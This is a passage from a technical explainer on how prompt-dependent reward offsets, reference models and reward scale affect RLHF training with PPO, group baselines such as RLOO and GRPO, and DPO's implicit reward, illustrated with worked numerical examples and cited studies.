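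The usual baseline is the policy's average score on the prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call the value. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) cites a result that this baseline minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. In the example, it does when the policy writes each response half the time, but not in general. If the policy writes the first response 80% of the time, subtracting the average score of 0.2 from the scores of 0.5 and −1 leaves the gradient estimate with a standard deviation of 0.36, while subtracting −0.7 leaves none. Both baselines remove the offset as long as they shift by the same amount as the scores.

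### PPO's value network

PPO, which Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used, learns its baseline with a value network, usually a second copy of the language model. The network predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. According to Lambert, it predicts the reward after the KL penalty, separately at every token, and is trained to minimize squared error. The advantage is free of the offset only if the value network has learned c(x) for that prompt. With tens of thousands of training prompts, the network has to infer the offset largely from each prompt's text.

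Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that PPO can respond differently to two reward models that differ only by prompt offsets. In the simplest case the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the value network's prediction. Adding c(x) to the scores leaves the advantage unchanged only if V(x) also rises by c(x). If runs with and without the offset start from the same value network, V(x) is initially the same in both, so their first updates differ. How long the difference lasts depends on how fast the value network learns, which the theorem doesn't cover.

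Some implementations slow that learning down. Lambert's example code can limit how far a prediction moves from what it was when the responses were sampled, with 0.2 as a typical setting. At that setting, a network whose prediction is 4 too low would need about 20 rounds of sampling to correct the error.

The error also varies across the tokens of a response. PPO commonly computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, in which a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much an unexpected reward at the end of the text affects the advantages of earlier tokens. If the value network's predictions leave out an offset of 4 at every token, and future rewards are not discounted, a token k places before the end gets an advantage that is 4λ^k too high. With λ = 0.95, the excess is 4 at the last token, about 2 at 14 tokens before it, and about 0.02 at 100 tokens before it.

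PPO's clipping can turn this noise into bias. To prevent large changes, PPO stops rewarding increases in a response's probability beyond, say, 1.2 times its old value, and decreases below 0.8 times. Suppose the policy again writes each response half the time, and training uses one sampled response until the clip stops it. With correct advantages of 0.75 and −0.75, sampling either response brings the first response's probability to 60%. If the value network doesn't account for the offset of 4, the advantages are 4.75 and 3.25. Sampling the first response still raises its probability to 60%, but sampling the second lowers the first's probability to 40%, so the average change is zero. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common, which is often too few to reach the clipping limit.

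Clipping scores can change the gaps between them, and no baseline can restore those gaps. If a program caps scores at 4, then 4.5 and 3 become 4 and 3, and the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1. If the offset were 10 instead of 4, the scores would be 10.5 and 9, both would be capped at 4, and the preference between the two responses would be lost. Wu and colleagues list reward clipping among the settings that earlier studies linked to PPO's instability.

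### Remedies from 2020 to 2024

The first remedy was to shift all scores by the same amount before reinforcement learning, as Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did. This leaves less to learn for a value network that starts near zero, but it doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Under the second reward model in the example, subtracting the overall mean of 2.625 gives −0.625 and −1.625 for prompt 1 and 1.875 and 0.375 for prompt 2. Without a further baseline, the policy would avoid whatever it wrote for prompt 1 and repeat whatever it wrote for prompt 2.

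In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) built the baseline into the reward model. They had found that an ordinary reward model scored different types of task at different levels, and suspected that PPO was copying the style of high-scoring tasks into others. Their advantage model predicts how much better a response is than the expected response to the same prompt. This change amounts to a prompt offset, which doesn't affect the ranking loss, so they added a penalty that discourages winners from scoring above 2.5 and losers from scoring below −2.5. For a given gap between the two scores, the penalty is smallest when they are equally far from zero, so it pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero.

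The advantage model ranked pairs about as accurately as the ordinary one (69.4% against 69.3% on the public HH-RLHF data), and its calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual preference rates, was 3.48, compared with 4.70 for the ordinary model. Each model then provided the reward for training a 176-billion-parameter language model with PPO for 100 steps, and GPT-4 compared the results with the language model before reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the advantage model won 14.9% of comparisons and lost 10.4%, while the one trained with the ordinary model won 12.7% and lost 12.6%. On 1,704 examples that tested whether the policy kept its earlier skills, the advantage model's policy lost 8.4% and the ordinary model's policy lost 29.3%.

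The penalty also limits how large the scores become, which could restrain the policy even if there were no offsets. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing them. Peng and colleagues also normalized the ordinary model's scores with a moving average, and training was still unstable. This would be expected if differences between prompts caused the instability, since a moving average subtracts nearly the same number from every score in a batch.

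Also in 2023, Wu and colleagues removed the value network. Their method, pairwise PPO (P3O), samples two responses to each prompt and uses each one's score as the baseline for the other. The derivation starts from the policy gradient with the average score as its baseline b. Writing that average as a sum over a second response y2 turns r(x, y1) − b into r(x, y1) − r(x, y2), so the offset cancels exactly. The better-performing version clips the two responses' probability ratios jointly instead of separately.

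Experiments with P3O covered Reddit summarization and HH-RLHF dialogues, with policies of up to six billion parameters. On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the starting model's in 69.3%. P3O also got higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. However, P3O updates on whole responses instead of single tokens, so its lead over PPO may not come from handling the offset. An online version of DPO, which is also unaffected by the offset, got higher reward than PPO but moved further from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to P3O's in only 45.4% of comparisons.

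Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, kept PPO but changed its reward. They worked on ChatGLM, a chatbot from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Before training, they generated one reference response y_ref to each prompt. During training, the reward was

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

minus the KL penalty. The offset cancels, but the level now depends on how good the reference response happened to be. In the example, the two responses to prompt 2 earn 0 and −1.5 if the reference is the better response, and 1.5 and 0 if it is the worse one. The value network must still learn this level, but it is at most as large as the gaps between responses, whereas an offset has no limit.

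They used no normalization of rewards or advantages other than the subtraction. They also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with the same settings but without the reference. Reward rose similarly in both runs, and the run with the reference started near zero, which they credit with steadier training. They also write that the run without the reference drifted less far from the starting model "as expected", which contradicts their case for the method and may be a slip. Their headline result, that human judges preferred the trained model in 30% of cases and the starting model in 15%, measures the whole training procedure, so it isn't evidence for the subtraction itself.

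### Subtracting a group's mean

The methods that have spread since then compute their baseline from several responses to the same prompt. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the policy writes K responses, and the baseline for each is the mean score of the other K − 1. Suppose four summaries of the beach post score 3.2, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.6. The other three average 2.13 for the first summary, so its advantage is 1.07, and the remaining advantages are 0.27, −0.27 and −1.07. Adding 100 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Lambert points out that leaving out a response's own score keeps the gradient exactly unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that response.

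The baseline is a noisy estimate of the average score, but the offset no longer affects the noise in the gradient estimate. In the two-response example, the standard deviation of that estimate is 0.375 with two samples per prompt and 0.15 with four. Without a baseline, the standard deviation with four samples would be 0.06 if the scores were 0.5 and −1, but 0.94 if they were 4.5 and 3. With two samples, RLOO has the same gradient as P3O before clipping.

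Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean score of the whole group, including the response itself. For a group of K responses, this multiplies each RLOO advantage by (K − 1)/K, or 0.75 for four responses, and keeps its sign. GRPO then divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which changes their scale. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as changing only the reward side of PPO, since the clipping rule stays the same. The offset can no longer flip the sign of an advantage, so it can't make PPO's clipping push a response the wrong way.

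Developers also choose these methods to save memory. PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that the value network roughly doubles the memory a run needs, and says that when its predictions drift, the policy's updates drift too. The paper is discussing tasks where a program checks the answer. Training on those tasks already samples many attempts per prompt, so the baseline requires no extra samples. However, PPO's value network can give each token its own credit, while RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage.

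*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPO with a value network as typical for training on human preferences, and group baselines as typical for reasoning. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) still calls PPO the standard choice but describes a growing family of group-based variants, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO with a learned reward model, so GRPO isn't limited to tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, many reasoning projects have also turned off the KL penalty. Turning it off doesn't affect whether the offset cancels.

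### Fixed penalties for unfinished answers

Subtracting a baseline works only if every response to a prompt carries the same offset. A fixed reward breaks this condition. Suppose a developer gives −1 to any response that runs out of space before it ends, in place of the reward model's score. Let the reference model write a good finished answer 40% of the time, a weak finished answer 40% of the time and an unfinished one 20% of the time. If the reward model scores the finished answers 0.5 and −1 before any offset, then with β = 1 the optimal policy is:

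| Offset on the reward model's scores | Good finished answer | Weak finished answer | Unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| −4 | 14% | 3% | 83% |

Here the offset changes the optimum, so more samples would not help. With an offset of −4, an unfinished answer's penalty score of −1 is higher than the scores of the finished answers, so training favors unfinished answers. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't fix this. In a group with one response of each kind, the finished answers score −3.5 and −5 and the unfinished one scores −1, so the unfinished answer gets an advantage of 2.17 and both finished answers get negative advantages.

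A developer could instead subtract a fixed amount from the reward model's score for the unfinished answer. All three responses would then include the same offset, but the reward model would have to score cut-off text, which may be rare in its training data. The developer could also set the unfinished answer's score relative to the group, for example one point below the lowest-scoring finished answer.

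The same problem arises with any option that has a fixed reward. Kim and colleagues describe a proposal by Kalai and colleagues (2025) to reduce false statements by giving "I don't know" a reward of zero, correct answers a positive reward and incorrect ones a negative reward. This requires a reward scale on which zero already separates correct answers from incorrect ones. With scores from preference data, the offset could make every answer to one prompt score above "I don't know" and every answer to another prompt score below it.

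### Rewards at several steps or turns

Offsets can also change the optimum when a reward model scores every turn of a conversation, because the policy's own replies help determine the later offsets. Suppose a user asks a vague question and the policy can either ask for details or answer at once. Both replies score 1 on the first turn, and the best second reply to either scores 1 before any offset. The reward model also adds an offset of 3 to every second-turn reply that follows an immediate answer, so the totals are 2 for asking and 5 for answering. If the reference model chooses each first reply half the time and β = 1, the optimal policy answers at once 95% of the time, although the comparisons provide no evidence that this is better.

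A baseline for the first prompt doesn't remove this preference. If the policy produces one conversation of each kind, the group mean is 3.5, and the advantages are −1.5 for asking and 1.5 for answering. The preference data used by Hou and colleagues leaves the level of a reward model's scores on later turns undetermined. Their dialogues averaged 2.4 turns, and each annotator chose between two responses to the same dialogue history, so nobody compared a reply after one history with a reply after another.

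Kim and colleagues work out which shifts are harmless when each step of a response has its own reward. Let s be the text so far, s′ the text after the next step, and γ the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Two step-level rewards have the same KL-regularized optimal policy if they differ by

φ(s) − γφ(s′)

for some function φ of the text. If the whole response is a single step, s is the prompt and s′ is the end of the episode, where φ is zero, so the shift is φ(x), an ordinary prompt offset. With several steps, whatever a shift adds at one step it must take back at the step before. In the conversation example with γ = 1, adding 3 after an immediate answer would be harmless only if the immediate answer itself also lost 3 on the first turn. The first-turn comparisons rule that out, because they fix the gap between the two first replies at 0.

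Adding the same constant to every reward preserves the optimal policy if every response has the same number of steps. If the policy determines when a response ends, the constant favors longer responses. For example, adding 1 to the reward at each step adds 10 points to a ten-step solution but only 4 to a four-step solution.

Regret-based Preference Optimization replaces the reward with regret, which is the value of acting optimally from the current text minus the value of the step taken. Both values contain φ(s), so it cancels. On the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1%, compared with 32.9% for DPO and 52.3% for KTO, which learns from responses individually labeled good or bad. The new method also accounts for which policy generated the training data, so these results don't show how much the offset matters.

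Another approach is to compare continuations of the same partial text. *AMIR-GRPO* describes one such method, TreeRPO, which branches a chain of reasoning at intermediate points and computes group-relative rewards at each one. If the branches in a group share all the text before the branching point, they share the offset, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The subtraction also removes any information about whether that point was a good one to reach. Learning which first reply leads to a better conversation would require annotators to compare whole conversations that begin with the same prompt. A reward model trained on those choices would give each conversation one score, with an offset that depends only on the opening prompt, which the policy doesn't write.

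## The reward implied by direct preference optimization

Developers who use direct preference optimization (DPO) can compute a score for any response from the trained policy and its reference model, without training a separate reward model. They use these implicit rewards to rank responses and label new preference pairs. Unlike an ordinary reward model's scores, the implicit rewards for a prompt can't all be shifted up or down by the same amount, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Their overall level depends on what the reference model tends to write, so it doesn't show whether the prompt's responses are good or bad.

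### Inverting the optimal policy

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues use it in the opposite direction. Taking the logarithm of

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for all responses to x. It is therefore a prompt offset and cancels from the difference between two scores:

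r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β log(π\*(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π\*(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x))

Replacing the unknown π\* with a trainable policy π, and putting the difference into the usual loss, gives the DPO loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the loss of an ordinary reward model whose score happens to be

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

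which is the implicit reward. Training normally starts with π equal to π_ref, so every response begins with a score of 0 and every predicted preference is 50%. Each step then raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of β times one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice.

The β log Z(x) term cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. If annotators compared a response to x1 with a response to x2, the loss would contain β log Z(x1) − β log Z(x2), and DPO would have to estimate the sums it was designed to avoid.

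### Why Z(x) always equals 1

The implicit reward has a partition function like any other reward, and its value is the same for every policy:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

The only assumption is that the reference model gives every response some probability. The equation holds throughout training, however good or bad the policy is. Adding an offset c(x) to the implicit reward would multiply the sum by exp(c(x)/β), so the sum stays at 1 only if c(x) is 0. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that among rewards that differ only by prompt offsets, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward.

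DPO therefore fixes an anchoring. At the optimum, the implicit reward is the explicit reward minus β log Z(x). The two beach summaries, with scores of 2.2 and 3.2 and a log Z of 2.72, get implicit rewards of −0.52 and 0.48. If the reward model had scored them 102.2 and 103.2, log Z would have been 102.72 and the implicit rewards would have been the same.

Leaving β log Z(x) out of the reward also suits reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this term as the value of the reference policy, with the KL penalty taken into account, and note that keeping it in the reward could make the policy gradient noisy. Earlier work subtracted the score of a human-written response, which they describe as a single-sample estimate of the term.

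However, the level depends on the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a true reward of 1 and B with a true reward of 0, and let β = 1. If the reference model writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, then

Z = 0.2 × e + 0.8 = 1.34

and the optimal policy writes A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. The implicit rewards are log(0.405/0.2) = 0.70 for A and log(0.595/0.8) = −0.30 for B. Now keep the true rewards and change only the reference model:

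| Reference probability of A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | −0.86 |

The gap is 1 in every row, so the predicted share of people who prefer A is always 73%. But A's score is close to 1 if the reference model rarely writes it and close to 0 if the reference model usually writes it. If the rows were four prompts with equally good answers, a cut-off of 0.5 would accept A on only two of them.

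### A high average shows distance from the reference

A developer might track the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses during training, as one would track the average score in reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, that average is

Σ_y π(y|x) β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

In the example, the implicit reward averaged over the policy's own responses is 0.405 × 0.705 − 0.595 × 0.295, or about 0.11. This average is zero when the policy equals the reference model and positive however the two differ. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the same reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), here about −0.10, which can never be positive. A DPO policy that differs from its reference model therefore always scores higher than that model under its own implicit reward.

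The problem is clearer when the preference data is wrong. Suppose somebody swapped the labels, so that 95% of people appear to prefer B to A. DPO then produces a policy that writes B 99% of the time. Its implicit rewards are −2.73 for A and 0.21 for B, and its own responses average 0.17. The policy trained on correct labels averages only 0.11 under its own implicit rewards. Under the true rewards, however, the mislabelled policy averages 0.01 and the correct one 0.40. To compare the quality of two policies, a developer needs to score both with the same scorer on the same prompts.

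### Reading the score with the wrong reference

Computing an implicit reward takes two models, and developers who download a DPO-trained policy may not know which reference model went with it. If they use some other model ρ in its place, the score becomes

β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) = r̂(x, y) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Unlike a prompt offset, the extra term varies between responses to the same prompt, so it can change their ranking. In the example with reference probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, a uniform ρ gives A a score of log(0.405/0.5) = −0.21 and B a score of log(0.595/0.5) = 0.17. The policy learned from the data that A is better, but it still produces B more often because the reference model gave B a much higher probability. Scores computed with a uniform ρ reflect only how often the policy produces each response.

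Training with a different reference model has another effect. If the developer uses a uniform reference model from the start, DPO finds a different policy, but the gap between the implicit rewards is still correct as long as scoring uses the uniform reference model too:

| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Probabilities of A and B | Scores of A and B | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
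| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.70 and −0.30 | 73% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | uniform | 0.40 and 0.60 | −0.21 and 0.17 | 40% |
| uniform | uniform | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.38 and −0.62 | 73% |
| uniform | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.30 and −1.09 | 92% |

Rafailov and colleagues had to use a substitute reference model in their dialogue experiments because nobody had released the model that wrote the responses. They made it by fine-tuning a public model on the preferred responses. In the ideal case, such a substitute changes the policy DPO finds but not the reward gaps.

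Some people drop the reference model altogether and rank responses by the policy's probability. Since

log π(y|x) = r̂(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y|x)

this ranking mixes what the policy learned from preferences with what the reference model already tended to write. It also favors short responses, because every extra token adds a negative number to the log-probability.

### What happens when the reference is missing

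Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response checked by people. It measures within-prompt accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. They scored 14 DPO-trained models both with a reference model and by probability alone. Accuracy with the reference model ranged from 69.7% to 82.2%. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points for every model, and none exceeded 67%. Accuracy fell even though the bias towards short text should have helped the scores without a reference model, since the better responses in RewardBench are mostly no longer than the worse ones.

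Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 10 to 49 points on the safety questions and by 10 to 31 on the hard chat questions, but raised it on reasoning for 11 of the 14 models. Most of the reasoning pairs compare correct code with the same code containing a bug, and the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens. A language model may well assign the bug a low probability before any preference training, in which case adding log π_ref to the score would help.

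Three Qwen chat models also scored 25 to 36 points higher on the ordinary chat questions without a reference model. Their developers had not said which reference model they trained with, so the benchmark may have used the wrong one, which would explain why including it lowered their scores. Lambert and colleagues also deliberately tried a similar but incorrect base model and report that accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, although they give no figures for this test.

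Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the same difference while varying the KL coefficient. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, built on Mistral and Llama 2, on UltraFeedback, and tested how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly:

| β | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, probability alone | Llama 2, implicit reward | Llama 2, probability alone |
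|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses correctly about three times in four, while the policy's own probabilities did no better than guessing. The difference arises because log π(y|x) includes the reference model's log-probability as well as r̂/β. With a smaller β, r̂/β grows relative to that log-probability, and the two rankings converge.

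Liu and colleagues also tested whether training needs a reference model by replacing the implicit reward in the DPO loss with the policy's log-probability. Neither this loss nor one that used the plain probability of the response text as the reference beat DPO at its best β. DPO at that β also outperformed ORPO, which has no reference model, although the original ORPO results had favored ORPO. Swapping in a more capable reference model helped only when it resembled the model being fine-tuned, for example in architecture or pretraining data.

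### A denominator that is wrong on purpose

One result seems to contradict the finding that the wrong reference model ruins the score. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied models trained with several rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's policy as its reference model. They scored responses by the log-ratio of two models' probabilities and tried many pairings. Dividing by the original base model or the model before any preference training gave higher RewardBench accuracy than dividing by the last round's actual reference model.

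The arithmetic of repeated DPO suggests why. If π_0 is the starting model and π_t is the policy after round t, the log-ratios of three rounds add up to

log(π_1/π_0) + log(π_2/π_1) + log(π_3/π_2) = log(π_3/π_0)

If β is the same in each round, dividing by the starting model gives the sum of the implicit rewards from all three rounds, while dividing by the true reference model gives only the last round's reward. Where the final round changed little, that reward may be mostly noise. The base model is earlier still, so dividing by it also includes what the model learned from example answers.

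Across 221 pairs of models, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap between the two models' scores on a chat benchmark, and fell to about 50% when the gap was near zero. They took the numerator and denominator models from the same family and recommend that users do the same. With a similar but unrelated model, like the one Lambert and colleagues tried, every score would also reflect that model's own tendencies.

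The log-ratio also doesn't have to come from DPO. Xu and colleagues got useful rankings from models trained with several other preference methods. Such a ratio still satisfies Z(x) = 1 with respect to its own denominator, since that property requires only two probability distributions. But no preference loss guarantees that differences in the log-ratio between responses match people's choices.

### DPO policies compared with ordinary reward models

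Implicit rewards have become a standard kind of reward model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO-trained models as one of three families, alongside language models with a scoring layer and language models that generate a verdict. On RewardBench in 2024, the best DPO model scored 77.4 and the best ordinary reward model 89.0. The difference was larger on older sets of human preferences, where most leading DPO models scored around 50% and the leading ordinary models above 70%. Some ordinary models had trained on data from those sets, but others scored above 70% without doing so. The models also differ in size, starting point and data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of DPO.

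Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took three language models, of two and seven billion parameters, and trained each both as an ordinary reward model and with DPO on the same preference data. The two methods did about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the ordinary model was ahead in 52% of runs. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary model was ahead in more than 90% of runs, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

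Lin and colleagues then tested the models on data that differed from the training data in one respect at a time. Models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles, and models trained on UltraFeedback judged responses that a different language model had written to UltraFeedback prompts. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicitly trained reward model in both tests. Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work that learning to generate good responses is harder than learning to tell them from bad ones. The two training recipes also differed in learning rate and number of passes over the data, which could account for part of this small gap.

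To test whether the difference matters, Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The final model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with labels from the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. One round of DPO alone had reached 10.1%. Each label compared responses to the same prompt, so the anchoring of the implicit reward did not contribute to the gap.

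These results concern DPO models as judges and don't show that DPO policies write worse text on unfamiliar prompts. Rafailov and colleagues tested policies trained to summarize Reddit posts on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO policy's.

### Probability outside the compared pairs

The DPO loss contains the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser, and it depends on them only through their ratio. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, W, L and O, which the reference model writes with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Annotators compare W with L, and 73% choose W. Nobody judges O. With β = 1, these two policies have exactly the same loss:

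| | W | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, probability | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Policy 1, implicit reward | 0.58 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Policy 2, probability | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Policy 2, implicit reward | −1.41 | −2.41 | 0.81 |

Policy 2 correctly ranks W above L but almost never writes either. This is again the problem of unlinked responses, except that here the undetermined score of O is also the policy's probability of writing O. With an ordinary reward model, a developer could inspect O's score before training a policy on it.

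*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the movement of probability away from the preferred responses, and attributes it to the limits of a fixed dataset. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probabilities of tokens in general on the UltraFeedback validation set, and that a smaller β produced more tokens with very large changes. Their Llama 2 model trained with β = 0.005 produced degenerate text, yet its implicit reward still ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, so a test of within-prompt accuracy would not have revealed that the policy was unusable.

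Pairs with only one label make this worse, because the best-fitting gap is then infinite. The winner's implicit reward can't exceed −β log π_ref(y_w|x), since no probability is greater than 1, but the loser's has no lower limit. The gap must therefore eventually grow mostly by pushing the loser's probability towards zero, and the loss doesn't prevent the winner's from falling too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that the implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability. Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation, which first fits a separate reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce its score gaps, giving the policy a finite target.

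### When DPO and the two-stage procedure agree

Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine the preference probability for every pair of responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. The DPO loss is then lowest only when every implicit reward gap equals the true gap. Because probabilities must add up to 1, only one policy has those gaps. It is π\*, the policy that reinforcement learning would find with the true reward, the same reference model and the same β.

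Yang and colleagues argue that a further condition is necessary. In their theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data,

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

This condition requires the RLHF optimum to produce the preferred response more often than the other one. The example with reference probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 violates it, because log(0.2/0.8) is −1.39 and the right side is −1. With 73% of annotators choosing A, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1, which gives 40% for A and 60% for B, the same as the RLHF optimum. The condition seems to identify when both methods end with a policy that still favors the worse response. Yang and colleagues accept that such a policy is RLHF's optimal trade-off, but propose a constrained version of the objective that would rule it out.

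They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes weak when the reference model strongly disfavors the preferred response, so training may stall. But the weight on each pair depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It starts at β/2 for every pair, whatever the reference probabilities, and shrinks as the policy learns the reward gap, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a different limitation in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. DPO and a broad class of related losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already right. If the ideal policy writes A and B in proportion to people's preferences, 73% to 27%, and the reference model already does so, DPO with β = 1 raises A to 88%. The criticism applies equally to RLHF,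 because its KL-regularized optimum is the same policy, which multiplies the reference probabilities by the same factors whether or not the reference model needed correcting.

In practice, the largest differences come from which responses each method trains on. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO and similar methods need data covering the responses of every candidate policy, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best policy. PPO applies its KL penalty to fresh samples throughout training. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and its link to the KL penalty holds only at the optimum, so a policy partway through training can move far from the reference model on responses outside the data. Raheja and Pochhi also describe a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy.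 In the example with W, L and O, that penalty would distinguish the two policies, because the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.12 for policy 1 and 0.56 for policy 2.

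## Reward scale, annotator noise and the KL coefficient

How strongly a given KL coefficient β restrains the policy depends on the scale of the reward scores. Preference data determines that scale only relative to how random the annotators' choices are.

### What a 73% preference measures

Let the noise temperature T describe how random annotators' choices are for a given gap in true reward. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

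P(y1 preferred to y2, given x) = σ((r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))/T)

where r is the true reward. Doubling r and T together leaves every probability unchanged, so the choices reveal only r/T. The earlier examples set T to 1, which amounts to measuring reward in units of noise, and a fitted reward model always gives its scores in those units. If 73% of annotators prefer one beach summary to the other, the fitted gap is 1. The true gap could be 0.1 with T = 0.1, or 10 with T = 10.

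Changing T alone affects the choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that annotators label correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 and 75% of the time at T = 2. Halving the true reward gap between the two responses at T = 1 would cause the same drop, so a developer who sees only the 75% rate can't tell whether the annotators are noisy or the responses are close in quality.

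Assuming a different noise curve doesn't determine the reward scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model with Gaussian noise in which each response has its own average reward and standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change any preference probability.

### The gap divided by β

Putting the fitted score r/T into the formula for the optimal policy gives

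log(π\*(y1|x)/π\*(y2|x)) = log(π_ref(y1|x)/π_ref(y2|x)) + (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))/(Tβ)

The true gap, the noise and the KL coefficient affect the policy only through the last fraction. Doubling T therefore has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose two teams of annotators share the same true reward, under which one response is better by 1 point. The careful team has T = 0.5 and picks the better response 88% of the time, so the fitted gap is 2. The hurried team has T = 2 and picks it 62% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.5. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the better one 88% of the time with the careful team's data and 62% with the hurried team's. With β = 0.25, the hurried team's data would also give 88%. In general, a developer who wants to penalize each unit of KL divergence by λ points of true reward must set β to λ/T.

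Developers rarely need to know T for this purpose, because they can train policies with several values of β and keep the policy whose responses they like best. This sets the product Tβ directly. But a value of β that worked with one reward model may be wrong for another trained on different annotators' choices. It may also be wrong for one trained longer on the same choices, since longer training widens the gaps between the scores of two responses when the pair has a single label.

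A small β can also magnify a slight preference. If 51% of people prefer one response, the fitted gap is 0.04. With β = 0.01 and a reference model that favors neither response, the policy produces the majority's choice 98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that weak regularization can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

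### Dividing scores by their standard deviation

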